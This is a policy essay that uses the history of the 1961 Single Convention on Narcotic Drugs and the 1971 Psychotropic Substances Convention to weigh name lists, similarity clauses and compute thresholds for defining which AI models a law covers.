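# Listing AI models by name or by similar capability: what the 1961 drug convention's gap shows

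## How a law decides what it covers

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 United Nations treaty, limits certain drugs, including opium, morphine, heroin, coca and cannabis, to medical and scientific use. It covers the drugs on its lists, and officials can add others that resemble them. Amphetamines, barbiturates and LSD nevertheless stayed outside it, and in 1971 governments adopted a second treaty, the Convention on Psychotropic Substances, to control them. This history could be read as an argument against laws that list artificial intelligence (AI) models by name, on the grounds that such lists will miss later models.

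The 1961 treaty complicates this lesson because it had a similarity clause as well as a list. A similarity clause extends a law to unlisted items that resemble the listed ones. Article 3 of the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) lets officials add a substance whose abuse and ill effects resemble those of a drug already under control. We need to explain why this clause did not close the gap before we can ask whether a "similar capability" clause would do better in an AI law.

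The usual account of why states wrote a new drug treaty after 1961 is accurate but leaves out a choice that two UN bodies had. *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a brochure from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports that governments wrote the 1961 treaty for drugs with effects like those of cannabis, cocaine and opium, and that states judged a new treaty necessary after new drugs such as amphetamine-type stimulants appeared. The choice it omits lay with the Commission on Narcotic Drugs and the World Health Organization (WHO). The Commission, which today has 53 member governments, votes on which substances the drug treaties control. WHO, the UN's health agency, assesses each substance medically and recommends whether to control it.

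### Four ways to fix scope

The simplest way to set a law's scope is a closed list, which names each item the law covers and can be extended only by amending the law. *Legal Responses to New Psychoactive Substances in Europe* (Hughes and Blidaru, 2009), a study for the European Union's drugs agency, reported that only parliament could add a drug to the Czech Republic's list, which usually took about a year. In AI, the nearest example is a US export order that named two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

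Some laws list what they cover by name but let a minister, an agency or a commission add to the list. Hughes and Blidaru found that Denmark's health minister could put a new drug under control two or three days after the national health board recommended doing so. The 1961 treaty has four lists of this kind, called schedules, each with its own set of controls. Boister notes in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* that the schedules together define what the treaty covers and can change without amending the treaty itself. The AI counterpart is designation, an official decision that a particular model falls within a regulated class. The European Commission can designate models under the EU's AI Act.

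A similarity clause extends a law to things that are similar to what it already covers. The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 covers substances "substantially similar" to a listed drug in chemical structure and in effect. California legislators tried the same approach in a 2024 draft bill on AI, which would have covered models that performed similarly to models above a set size.

A law that uses a general definition or a numerical threshold doesn't need a listed item for comparison. The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016, as quoted in UNODC's *Legal Responses*, covers anything meant for human consumption that is "capable of producing a psychoactive effect". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Broad definitions tend to need lists of what they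 don't cover. The British act excludes food, alcohol, tobacco, caffeine and medicines. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the research group Institute for Law & AI, points out that the US regulator of toxic chemicals keeps an inventory of known chemicals. Unlike a drug left off a schedule, which escapes control, a chemical missing from this inventory counts as "new" and needs a licence.

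Few countries rely on one method. A table that UNODC maintains shows Canada using individual listing, a similarity rule and temporary bans. UNODC's *Different approaches to a multi-faceted problem* reports that 52 of 56 countries reviewed in March 2015 had responded to new drugs by adding specific substances to their lists. They did so even though, as UNODC's *New psychoactive substances (NPS)* puts it, "no sooner is one substance scheduled, than another one replaces it". The count shows that governments find lists usable, but not that the lists kept up with new drugs.

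### Who has to act before the law applies

Two similarity clauses can use nearly the same words and work differently. A self-executing clause covers an item as soon as the item meets the test, while a decision-dependent clause covers it only after an official body has found that it meets the test and added it to the list.

British law controls a family of compounds that differ from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, in specified ways. If a chemist makes a new variant that belongs to this family, the law applies to it immediately, even if no official has heard of it. Hughes and Blidaru describe such group definitions as controlling substances automatically. Under the 1961 treaty, the same variant is not controlled until WHO has recommended control and the Commission has voted for it, so either body can keep it uncontrolled by not acting.

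The wording of a clause does not reliably show which kind it is. Norway's drug regulation looks self-executing because it extended to "derivatives" of listed substances. But Hughes and Blidaru found that the national medicines agency assessed whether a substance was similar enough, although it did not then have to add the substance to the list. For this reason, they sorted national systems by how they functioned.

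Listing substances one at a time can be slow. At a Commission meeting in 2024, a speaker called international scheduling "reactive rather than proactive" and said that bringing a new substance under control often takes months or years, according to CND Blog. The Commission placed its first ten "new psychoactive substances" (recent drugs that neither treaty yet covered) under control in March 2015, and the total had reached 79 by October 2024, according to UNODC. That is about eight a year, with a separate vote on each.

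A self-executing clause applies without waiting for a listing decision, but somebody still has to judge similarity: first the seller, who must guess, and later a prosecutor and a court. An AI company would have to decide before release whether its model was "similar" to a regulated one, and might learn only in litigation that it had guessed wrong. Under a decision-dependent clause, the company can check the list. Numerical thresholds seem to avoid both the delay and the uncertainty, since they apply at once and a developer can check its own number, but that number may have little to do with the danger.

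### Rules that miss and rules that catch too much

A rule is underinclusive when it misses things it was meant to cover, and overinclusive when it covers things it was not meant to. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, takes both terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer and applies them to H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. If the purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive, because many vehicles emit none. If the purpose is to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because most loudspeakers are not in vehicles.

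Some misfit between a rule and its purpose is usually worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour penalises some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, yet drivers and police can apply it far more consistently than an instruction to "drive safely". Certainty is especially important in criminal law. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing an act that was not an offence when the person committed it, from which Hughes and Blidaru infer that drug laws should identify controlled substances clearly, one by one or in tightly defined groups. Uncertainty also affects companies, which may do more than the law requires out of caution or less by mistake.

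But a clear boundary also helps people who want to stay just outside it. Makers of "designer drugs" alter a controlled molecule slightly so that the product no longer matches the legal description. Nvidia did something similar with AI chips. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the results there as the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department had to issue a new rule a year later to stop those sales too. Every scope rule considered here involves this trade-off. The more exactly a law defines what it covers, the less it reaches things that its drafters did not foresee.

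A rule can also fit well at first and then stop fitting. The institute calls the general problem "misspecification", which occurs when a law relies on a term or number as a proxy for its real purpose and the proxy fails to serve that purpose. In the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress wrote detailed rules for digital tape recorders, which it expected to become the standard home device. The act's definition left out recordings on computer hard drives. When MP3 players that copied music from hard drives appeared, a federal appeals court held that the act did not apply, and the law was obsolete within six years. Nevada's pioneering 2011 statute on driverless cars had the opposite problem, defining them so loosely that it covered ordinary new models with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the statute and start again.

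The most instructive of the institute's cases for AI is the American control on supercomputer exports. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial machines abroad soon caught up. Officials raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, to 7,000 million in 1996, to 12,300 million in 1999 and three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. But by the late 1990s buyers could link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold for a single machine would have worked. The measure stayed in force until 2006. Officials had the power to update the rule and used it six times in seven years, but they changed only the threshold and kept applying it to individual machines.

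The institute selected these cases to illustrate failure, so they show how scope rules go wrong but not how often. It recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and letting agencies revise it fast. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), however, challenges the assumption that rapid technological change calls for similarly rapid lawmaking. If that is right, a narrow list has some merit, because whatever it omits stays free of the rule until somebody makes the case for including it.

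### What there is to measure in an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change with every major release. Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models must find some property that identifies the models their law applies to, which are usually called covered models.

Training compute is the property they have used most. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, likens it to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. The Biden order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before they start training and regulators can verify it afterwards. More compute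 also tends to produce a more accurate model, although particular abilities improve less smoothly than overall accuracy. Still, compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk, so a law that relies on compute can go wrong at either step.

One could measure capability directly with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A well-known one, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. But a developer can run a benchmark only once the model exists, which is too late for a law about training. Benchmarks also stop separating the leading models once they all score near the top, and researchers then build a harder test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises this habit for treating each outdated test as a local technical problem. Any clause about "similar performance" has to name a test, and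 that test may stop being useful while the clause is still in force.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the choice of measure harder. It can give the new model much of the stronger model's ability with far less compute. A distilled model can therefore do much of what a listed model does while being absent from the list and below a compute threshold. It is the closest thing in AI to a designer drug, a different item with a similar effect, though developers distil models mainly because it is cheap, regardless of the law.

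Companies can also replace their best models within months, because compute, algorithms and fine-tuning all advance quickly. The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The institute cites estimates that better algorithms added the equivalent of a doubled compute budget every nine months. Developers can also improve a finished model through fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected material that needs only a fraction of the original compute, so they can release a new version without building a model from scratch. These advances make any fixed threshold outdated. At one doubling every nine months, a capability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three years, a sixteenth as much. Meanwhile, compute gets cheaper, and more models that are no longer remarkable exceed the threshold. The institute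 therefore expects a compute threshold to soon become both underinclusive and overinclusive.

Lists of names also become outdated when the things they name change or fall out of use. Heroin is the same molecule it was in 1961, so its entry in the schedules still covers it. An entry for an AI model covers less of what people use as they move to its successor, and after each round of fine-tuning someone has to decide whether the new version is still the model on the list.

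## The 1961 Single Convention: one similarity clause, two results

Officials used the similarity clause in article 3 to control many opioids, the drugs that act like morphine. They did not use it to control amphetamines, barbiturates, tranquillizers or LSD, although several governments asked them to. The wording was the same in every case, so the results must have differed because of who had to agree and what they took "similar" to mean.

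### From notification to vote

Only WHO or a party (a state that has joined the treaty) can start a case under article 3, by notifying the UN Secretary-General that a schedule may need changing. The Secretary-General passes the notice and the evidence to all the parties, to the Commission and, if the notice came from a party, to WHO. The United Nations' *Conference for the adoption of a Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1964), the official record of the drafting conference, shows that India's delegate, Banerji, proposed letting any country, organisation or even individual with experience of a dangerous drug start a case. He later withdrew the amendment.

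While a case is pending, each party must consider provisionally applying the controls of Schedule I, the main list. The Commission can also order all parties to apply these controls provisionally. An earlier draft only let the Commission recommend provisional control. The British delegate, Green, rewrote the recommendation as a binding decision, and West Germany's delegate objected without success. This power doesn't require a finding from WHO, which is why Sweden later tried to use it.

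For permanent control, WHO must find that the substance is liable to "similar abuse" and produces "similar ill effects" as the drugs in Schedule I or II, or that chemists can convert it into one of them. WHO sends its finding to the Commission, which "may" add the substance in line with WHO's recommendation. Green explained that the Commission could refuse to follow WHO's advice but could not act without it. A listing binds each party from the day that party receives notice. Any party has ninety days from then to ask the UN Economic and Social Council to review the decision, and the drug stays under control in the meantime.

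A proposal can fail at several points. The parties and WHO may send no notice, WHO or the Commission may not act, the Commission may vote no, and the Council may reverse a listing. Article 3 sets no deadline for WHO or the Commission. The Council reviews only decisions "amending" a schedule, so a state can appeal a new listing but not the rejection of a listing it asked for.

The previous system had fewer points of failure. Boister explains in a note for the United Nations that under a 1948 protocol, WHO's experts could themselves place a new drug under international control if they found it capable of producing addiction. Britain would have preferred to leave such decisions with WHO in 1961 too. China's delegate, Liang, warned that the new route would cause a delay of about six months, because WHO's committee met in winter and the Commission in April. Banerji expected the Commission to disagree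 with WHO only very rarely. He may well have been right, but the trouble over amphetamines and LSD arose before WHO had made any finding for the Commission to disagree with.

### Why the drafters dropped the word "addiction"

The similarity test took its final form on 2 and 3 February 1961. A draft by the United States and Canada had required that a substance be "capable of producing or sustaining addiction". The American delegate, de Baggio, asked the committee to delete these words. He said some delegations and UN staff had pointed out that readers could misunderstand them, since the treaty was meant to cover definitely narcotic substances and their synthetic substitutes, not tranquillizers and barbiturates.

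Green also wanted to avoid the phrase, but for nearly the opposite reason. He told the committee that the new treaty was wider than the 1948 protocol and covered substances such as cannabis. He dropped the addiction test because it might keep certain drugs out, whereas the other delegate dropped it because it might seem to let certain drugs in. The adopted text took this paragraph from Green's version and mentions neither purpose. It compares new substances with listed ones without specifying how similar they must be.

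Banerji said de Baggio's explanation disturbed him, because the use of tranquillizers and barbiturates was growing and their producers would be free to exploit the market whatever the consequences for their customers. He was objecting to the exclusion as a policy, and his protest suggests that he understood de Baggio correctly. On 6 February the conference's Executive Secretary, Yates, also told the Technical Committee, which was drawing up the first schedules, that barbiturates, tranquillizers and alcohol were not to be included.

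Neither de Baggio nor Yates mentioned amphetamines. LSD did not come up either, and the Commission first discussed it two years later.

### Opioids: control before the market

For opioids, the clause worked largely as supporters of similarity clauses would hope. Bayer (1989), in *Development of the Convention on Psychotropic Substances, 1971*, reports that a "huge number" of substances resembling morphine or codeine came under international control because they were liable to similar abuse. Most of them never reached the market. István Bayer, who worked in the UN's Division of Narcotic Drugs from 1967 to 1973, describes the 1961 treaty as a working preventive instrument for opioids. His manuscript is unpublished and gives no count or dates for these listings, so it supports the general claim better than any estimate of the size of the effect.

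It probably helped that these drugs were not on sale. Few people defend a compound that has no patients, prescribing doctors or factories, and controlling it does little harm. WHO's experts had also been judging new synthetic drugs since 1948, and could compare them with morphine, the obvious standard.

Article 3 does not account for all of this success. In 1961 the Technical Committee wrote some entries to cover groups of chemicals. It agreed to follow the names of basic substances with a phrase covering their esters and salts, which are compounds made from the original molecule. The morphine entry was worded to cover its salts, esters and ethers, except those in Schedule II. Such entries are self-executing, so the morphine entry covers a new ester from the start, even though the treaty's similarity clause is decision-dependent.

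The committee also considered a much wider entry that would have covered any other product of the opium alkaloids in morphine's chemical family that had no medical or scientific use. Halbach, of WHO, thought this too broad, because the aim was to cover products that endangered public health. Canada's delegate proposed deleting the entry because the schedules could be amended at any time, and the committee agreed. The delegates gave up automatic coverage because they expected officials to use article 3 when a new drug required it. That expectation was reasonable for opioids but turned out to be too optimistic for other drugs.

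Officials also tolerated considerable overinclusion when controlling opioids. Sweden's delegate, Krook, complained about dextromethadone, a relative of the synthetic opioid methadone. He said experts had proved it was not addictive, yet it remained under control because the Commission thought it could be converted into a narcotic. He added that if convertibility covered anything a chemist could use, acetic acid would have to be controlled too. Halbach replied that nobody had proved dextromethadone harmless and that it was better to take precautions when in doubt. France suggested limiting the test to "easy" conversion, but the final text uses only the word "convertible". Eight years later, the UN's lawyers treated doubt about amphetamines as a reason not to control them.

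Opioids outside the group entries must still be listed individually, which is slow. The delay does little harm when a compound exists only in a laboratory, but more when sellers of fentanyl-type drugs are already replacing listed compounds with new ones.

### Fourteen years of declining to act

In 1954, seven years before the treaty, WHO's experts recommended that governments restrict amphetamines to medical prescription. The following year the Commission, which was then drafting the treaty, considered including them. According to Bayer, it felt that national measures would suffice "for the time being", because amphetamines were not addictive in the same sense as morphine or cocaine.

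Evidence from Japan soon made this position harder to defend. A report presented to WHO in 1956 estimated that 500,000 to 600,000 people there were abusing amphetamines, and that half of them were dependent. In response, the Commission found that the properties of amphetamines made them "analogous to addiction-producing substances". This sounds much like the test the treaty later adopted, but the Commission still recommended only national controls. In 1957 it recommended the same for barbiturates, which are sedatives, and asked governments to watch tranquillizers carefully.

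Near the end of the 1961 conference, Brazil, France, Turkey and three other states proposed a resolution on barbiturates, which delegates then widened to cover amphetamines and tranquillizers. Bayer reports that 25 states voted for it and that it missed the required two-thirds majority by one vote. One more vote would not have closed the gap in the treaty, because the resolution only recommended strict national control and asked the UN and WHO to examine whether international control was necessary and possible. A legal opinion that the United Nations (1969) printed in its *Juridical Yearbook* confirms that the resolution fell short of two-thirds but gives no figures, so the one-vote margin rests on the account of Bayer, who joined the UN staff six years after the conference.

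In 1962 the Commission voted ten to eight, with one abstention, against even studying international control of barbiturates. In 1965 WHO's experts recommended that governments license all producers of stimulants and sedatives, prohibit unauthorised possession and require permits for imports and exports. They thought governments could do this through national laws, a formal amendment to the 1961 treaty or a new treaty. They did not list Article 3, although it was the only international route that depended on WHO's own judgement.

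By then, several delegations on the Commission were worried about the work of controlling "millions of tablets". A single country might have 200 or more manufacturers, hundreds of wholesalers and thousands of retailers. The Commission set up a committee of ten states to study the problem. In August 1966 the committee called for international control with as little delay as possible, and suggested that amending the 1961 treaty might be quicker than writing a new one.

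### The refusal to list LSD

LSD should have been an easier case than amphetamines or barbiturates because it was mainly a street drug, and controlling it would not disrupt the supply of an everyday medicine. WHO's experts had described LSD abuse as a local problem in 1963, but in 1966 the committee of ten states singled it out as the most acute problem and said it required immediate action.

In January 1968 all members of the Commission agreed that governments should place LSD and similar hallucinogens under the strictest controls. Twenty-two countries had already done so. Ghana, India and the USSR proposed adding these hallucinogens to Schedules I and IV of the 1961 treaty as a first step, because they considered the drugs at least as dangerous as heroin. Schedule IV is for the most dangerous drugs, and each government decides whether local conditions call for a complete ban on them outside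 research.

The majority refused. Its stated reason, which Bayer quotes from the Commission's report, was that governments' discretion under Schedule IV might make national controls too severe or too lenient. This argument is weak because the same discretion applied to every drug in Schedule IV, and all of them were also subject to the binding controls of Schedule I. The Commission then adopted a resolution that only recommended banning the use of LSD outside approved medical and scientific institutions, which left governments more freedom than the treaty would have.

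Bayer suspected other motives. The 1961 treaty had been in force only since 1964, and some members feared that extending it so soon would discourage other governments from joining. Those who wanted a new treaty also worried about a "triggering effect". If the Commission listed LSD under article 3, it would be harder to explain why amphetamines could not be listed too. Bayer presents both motives as assumptions, but a UN Secretariat document supports the second. In it, the Secretariat warned that listing LSD alone would make the omission of stimulants and sedatives look illogical, and that a later treaty for those drugs would make the contradiction worse.

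As a result, whether LSD was listed depended on what governments decided about much more widely used medicines. Governments could leave LSD off the list because adding it would set an awkward precedent, without having to show that it was unlike heroin.

### Sweden's six stimulants

Sweden had controlled amphetamines as narcotics since 1944, but by the late 1960s people there, as in some other countries, were injecting them. Sweden wanted international controls to match its own.

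Sweden first tried in the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, in 1968. Together with Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Yugoslavia, it moved a resolution asking the Assembly to recommend six stimulants for Schedule I. The Assembly was a sensible place to start, since the Commission could not list anything permanently without WHO. But a UN representative told the Assembly that the UN Office of Legal Affairs believed article 3 did not cover these drugs. The Assembly adopted a different resolution, which noted that the Commission was already developing a new treaty. Bayer's closing chronology lists the Swedish proposal as rejected, but according to his fuller account the Assembly never voted on it.

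In 1969 Sweden notified the Secretary-General under article 3 and asked the Commission to order provisional control of amphetamine, dexamphetamine, methamphetamine, methylphenidate, phenmetrazine and pipradol while the case was pending. Provisional control would have taken effect without a WHO finding.

In an opinion dated 20 January 1969, the Office of Legal Affairs advised against placing amphetamines under provisional control. It argued that the Commission could not provisionally control a substance if there was reason to think the substance lay outside the treaty. On this reading, the Commission had to decide whether the treaty covered amphetamines before it could control them even temporarily. But provisional control is meant to apply during the procedure for deciding whether a new drug is similar enough.

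The Commission divided three ways. India, the USSR and others wanted to use the 1961 treaty. Sweden and Yugoslavia wanted to use it for the six stimulants and leave other drugs to a new treaty. Canada, the United States and others held that the 1961 treaty could not and should not cover any of these drugs. The Commission did not adopt the Swedish proposal.

Bayer's account mentions no WHO finding under article 3 on any of these stimulants or on LSD. WHO, which was responsible for applying the similarity test, never ruled on these drugs, so the test did not produce a wrong result in these cases.

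### How similar is similar enough?

The opinion that the United Nations published is the fullest statement of the case against using article 3, and parts of it are persuasive. Its argument is that similarity comes in degrees and the treaty does not specify the degree required, so one must look at its drafting history. During the drafting, delegates regarded amphetamines, barbiturates and tranquillizers as outside the treaty, even though they knew that amphetamines had some similarity to cocaine and the other two groups some similarity to morphine. On this reasoning, the treaty must require a higher degree of similarity than these drugs have.

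The Office also warned that, under a looser reading, if the Commission added one drug with a small degree of similarity, it would have to add every other drug that was equally similar. The parties' obligations might then grow far beyond what they had accepted when they joined.

The historical claim is well supported for barbiturates and tranquillizers. While proposing the wording of article 3, De Baggio said that the treaty was not meant to cover them, and Yates said much the same. The conference's President ruled that the resolution on barbiturates, amphetamines and tranquillizers would have been out of order if it had proposed changing the treaty, and nobody challenged him.

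The claim is weaker for amphetamines, since the statements by de Baggio and Yates did not mention them. The Office relied mainly on the Commission's decisions of 1955 and 1956 and on the President's ruling. But the Commission had decided in 1955 only that national controls were enough for the time being, which does not show that amphetamines could never qualify. The Office cited the Commission's 1956 resolution because it recommended only national measures, but did not mention that the Commission had called amphetamines analogous to addictive drugs in the same resolution.

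The argument from history fails for LSD. The Office identified three groups of drugs that the drafters had in mind, and hallucinogens were not one of them. The Commission had not yet discussed LSD, so the drafters could hardly have reached an understanding about it.

Bayer's more serious charge is that the UN's lawyers changed their minds. He writes that UN legal experts assured delegates in 1961 that the treaty would easily allow any other substance to be added later, and that the Office took the opposite view in 1968. The UN conference records give this charge little support. Yates's statement to the Technical Committee in 1961 is consistent with the Office's later view. Yates was speaking about the first schedules, so a lawyer could still have told delegates that substances could be added in future. But de Baggio was speaking about additions, and he excluded barbiturates and tranquillizers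 from those too. Bayer was not yet on the UN staff in 1961, and his charge remains unproven.

India and the USSR replied more directly that the Secretary-General's interpretation did not bind anyone, because the parties themselves determined the scope of their treaty. The Office nearly conceded this. It wrote that its doubts "would not be practically important if all the Parties were agreed", but that the parties did not appear to agree. This condition is odd because article 3 requires a finding by WHO and a decision by the Commission, not the agreement of every party. In practice, it allowed states that opposed listing to create the disagreement that then counted as a legal reason against it.

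The Office's demand for consistency is partly reasonable, because a body that lists one drug and ignores another just like it can be accused of acting arbitrarily. In 1968 the Office suggested that a WHO finding would be legally doubtful if WHO recommended some drugs but not others that were equally similar. But article 3 deals with substances one at a time, as notifications arrive. If WHO had to judge every comparable drug before recommending the first, the procedure could hardly ever begin.

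The Office's first argument could be made about any law that relies on similarity. If a statute covers AI models of "similar capability" to a listed one but doesn't say how similar or in what respect, whoever applies it later has to decide. Those who want a narrow reading will look for evidence that the drafters had only certain models in mind, and they will often find some.

### Adolf Lande and the American delegation

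Bayer's best evidence about the origin of the exclusion comes from Adolf Lande, Deputy Executive Secretary of the 1961 conference, who helped to draft the treaty. In a 1973 study that Bayer quotes, Lande wrote that the conference had reached its understanding "particularly at the insistence of the American delegation". He believed the Americans feared that adding amphetamines, barbiturates and tranquillizers would overburden the control system and fatally weaken a campaign against narcotics that had taken more than half a century of work. They also seem to have thought the system unsuitable for barbiturates and tranquillizers because patients consumed these in far larger quantities than even the most popular narcotic medicines.

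The conference records partly confirm this. The American delegate, de Baggio, explained the exclusion in committee, and Lande was at the meeting. But de Baggio attributed the concern to several delegations and to UN staff, which suggests the exclusion was less the work of one country. He also gave none of the reasons that Lande later supplied. Lande wrote that the delegation was "obviously" motivated by the first fear and "appears" to have held the second view, which suggests he was inferring its motives.

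Lande was not neutral, either. In 1968 he represented the international boards that supervised the narcotics treaties and argued firmly for a new treaty, so it suited his position to say that the old one could never have covered these drugs. But he did not claim that the drugs were harmless or unlike narcotics. He said the Americans were worried about workload and the supply of medicines.

### Medicines, workload and ratification

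The practical objections may have mattered more than the legal ones. In 1968 Canada, France, Japan, Mexico, Britain and the United States told the Commission that article 3 was unsuitable for controlling all these drugs and should not be used, "whether or not any legal basis could be found". A legal opinion in favour of listing would not change the position of governments that hold this view.

They had reason to worry about the workload. Under Schedule I, everyone who makes, trades or dispenses a drug needs a licence and must record each transaction, and patients need a prescription. Each government must also submit yearly estimates of how much of the drug it will need. These rules suited morphine, which a limited number of firms produced. They would have meant far more work for amphetamines in the United States, where Bayer puts consumption in 1966 at 35 tablets per person. Before 1968,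 American companies sold hundreds of "mood-modifying" preparations, most of which combined amphetamines with barbiturates.

Hungary, which controlled amphetamines as narcotics, consumed 0.0007 tablets per person in 1966, one fifty-thousandth of the American figure. Its example shows that a country could apply narcotic controls to amphetamines. The controls may not have caused the whole difference in consumption, since the two countries also had very different economies and pharmaceutical markets.

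There were ways to reduce the burden. Schedule II already exempted codeine and similar medicines from the prescription requirement. Ghana, India and the USSR suggested listing amphetamines and LSD immediately and adding one or two milder schedules, by amendment, for barbiturates and tranquillizers. Sweden's proposal was narrower still, covering only six stimulants. The objection about mass-market medicines, though strong against putting every sedative into Schedule I, was therefore much weaker against Sweden's proposal.

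Canada's delegate said that if the Commission imposed provisional control, some governments that were preparing to join the treaty would probably stay out. This was plausible for a treaty only five years in force, and no one could test it without taking the risk. But it had little to do with whether amphetamines resemble cocaine. Under a decision-dependent clause, the officials who vote may refuse for reasons unrelated to the test in the text.

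The Commission's next step weakens the claim that the controls were unsuitable. Instead of the Swedish proposal, it adopted a resolution drafted by nine states, including Canada, Britain and the United States. The resolution urged governments to apply to the same six stimulants national controls "corresponding as closely as possible" to those of Schedule I, until a new treaty came into force. So the states that had opposed listing were willing to recommend much the same controls at the national level, but not to make them an obligation under the 1961 treaty. Later in 1969 the governments that had wanted to use article 3 dropped their opposition to a separate treaty, and the Commission began work on a draft.

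## The 1971 Convention: a new list and a harder test

In January and February 1971, delegates from 71 states met in Vienna and turned the Commission's draft into the Convention on Psychotropic Substances. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances 1971* (1977) defines a "psychotropic substance" as any substance listed in one of the treaty's four schedules. A new drug with the same effects as LSD is therefore not a psychotropic substance under the treaty until the Commission adds it to a schedule.

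WHO's experts disliked this use of the word. Doctors apply "psychotropic" to a large class of medicines, many of which do not cause dependence, and the experts thought the treaty's narrower meaning would confuse people. They suggested adding "dependence-producing". The Commission declined, and Bayer offers two likely reasons. Some members doubted that hallucinogens cause dependence at all, and many of the barbiturates that the Commission was about to leave off the list undeniably did.

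### From 226 substances to 32

WHO's expert committee worked from compiled data on 226 drugs and herbs, covering each one's chemical structure, symptoms of intoxication, main dangers and likely potential for abuse. The committee recommended controlling 38 of them, for which it judged the evidence "clear and unequivocal". It sorted these into four groups by weighing their risk to public health against their medical usefulness, and the groups became the treaty's schedules.

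The committee then named 69 more drugs that it believed belonged in the two lower groups "by analogy". They closely resembled the recommended drugs in structure, action, medical use or the way people took them, but researchers had not finished studying directly whether they caused dependence. The committee did not suggest that these drugs were safer, and it warned that four well-documented barbiturates were probably no worse than the others and that researchers knew more about them because they had sold well.

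| Schedule | WHO's grounds for control | Recommended | Named "by analogy" | Adopted in 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Especially serious risk, very limited medical use if any | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| II | Substantial risk, little to moderate medical use | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| III | Substantial risk, moderate to great medical use | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| IV | Smaller but significant risk, little to great medical use | 18 | 39 | 11 |
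| Total | | 38 | 69 | 32 |

In 1970 the Commission attached the 38 recommended drugs to its draft and omitted the 69 analogues. Bayer takes this as a clear sign that most members wanted to control as few substances as possible. The current schedules, published by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors how governments apply the drug treaties, allow a rough check on the decision. At least nine of the 69 appear in INCB's *List of Psychotropic Substances under International Control* (2024), including the sedatives nitrazepam and oxazepam and the appetite suppressant phentermine, but more than half do not. WHO's judgement by analogy was therefore right about some drugs years before the Commission acted, but listing all 69 in 1971 would also have brought in dozens that the Commission has never added. Some of those may have gone out of use.

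At the conference, the main manufacturing and exporting countries tried to keep the list short and the controls light, while many developing countries that imported the drugs wanted strict rules. Bayer found the debate over prescriptions absurd, because industrialised countries that already required prescriptions for sedatives at home opposed a general requirement in the treaty, and countries where village markets sold antibiotics freely insisted on one.

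The conference rejected every proposal to add a substance. Australia had proposed adding seven more barbiturates, arguing that drugs of their type generally carried a greater risk of abuse than the long-acting ones already in the draft. Delegates moved phencyclidine (PCP) from Schedule IV up to Schedule II. They also deleted six drugs from Schedule IV: aminorex, chloral hydrate, chlordiazepoxide, diazepam, methohexital and paraldehyde.

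Diazepam and chlordiazepoxide, better known as Valium and Librium, were widely used tranquillizers. Bayer attributes their removal to "very strong industrial lobbying". He writes that barbital and phenobarbital stayed on the list, although nobody had reported abuse of them in 1971, because they were old drugs with no "protectors". As joint secretary of the conference's Technical Committee, he was well placed to know, but he names no company and doesn't describe any specific approach to a delegation. *The Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), an article in the UN's *Bulletin on Narcotics*, lists the six deletions but gives no reason for them.

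The Commission later put both tranquillizers, along with aminorex, into Schedule IV. They were still missing from the schedules the United Nations printed in 1977, so the omission lasted at least six years. Views about methaqualone, another sedative, changed faster. In 1971 the American delegation tried to have it deleted, arguing that it needed no international control. A few years later the United States asked the Commission to move it up to Schedule II, and the Commission agreed.

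### What WHO has to show

The two treaties give WHO and the Commission similar roles, but the 1971 treaty makes it harder to add a drug at almost every stage.

| | 1961 treaty | 1971 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What WHO must find about the drug | Abuse and ill effects similar to those of a drug in Schedule I or II, or convertibility into one | Either dependence together with specified effects on the central nervous system, or abuse and ill effects similar to those of any listed substance |
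| What WHO must also show | Nothing more | Sufficient evidence of actual or likely abuse that amounts to a public health and social problem warranting international control |
| What the Commission may do | Accept or refuse WHO's recommendation | Accept it, refuse it or choose another schedule, taking account of economic, social, legal and administrative factors |
| Votes needed | Simple majority | Two-thirds of the Commission's members |
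| Control while a case is pending | The Commission can order it | Parties need only examine the possibility |
| When a listing takes effect | When a party receives notice | 180 days after the notice |

The treaty also lets a party opt out of part of a new listing. The United States and several other delegations wanted a right to reject listings altogether, but the Commission chose a draft without one. The conference compromised by letting a party give notice, in "exceptional circumstances", that it cannot apply all the controls, though it must still apply a minimum set.

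Bayer describes how the odd double test arose. Some delegations thought a test of dependence was enough, while others doubted that LSD would pass it. The drafters therefore wrote the dependence route with amphetamines and barbiturates in mind and added the similarity route for hallucinogens. Because these routes could have covered many other stimulants and sedatives, the conference also required evidence of a public health and social problem. Delegates were short of time, and most of the specialists were absent, when they combined these opposing positions in one paragraph. Lande later needed 15 pages of legal commentary to explain it.

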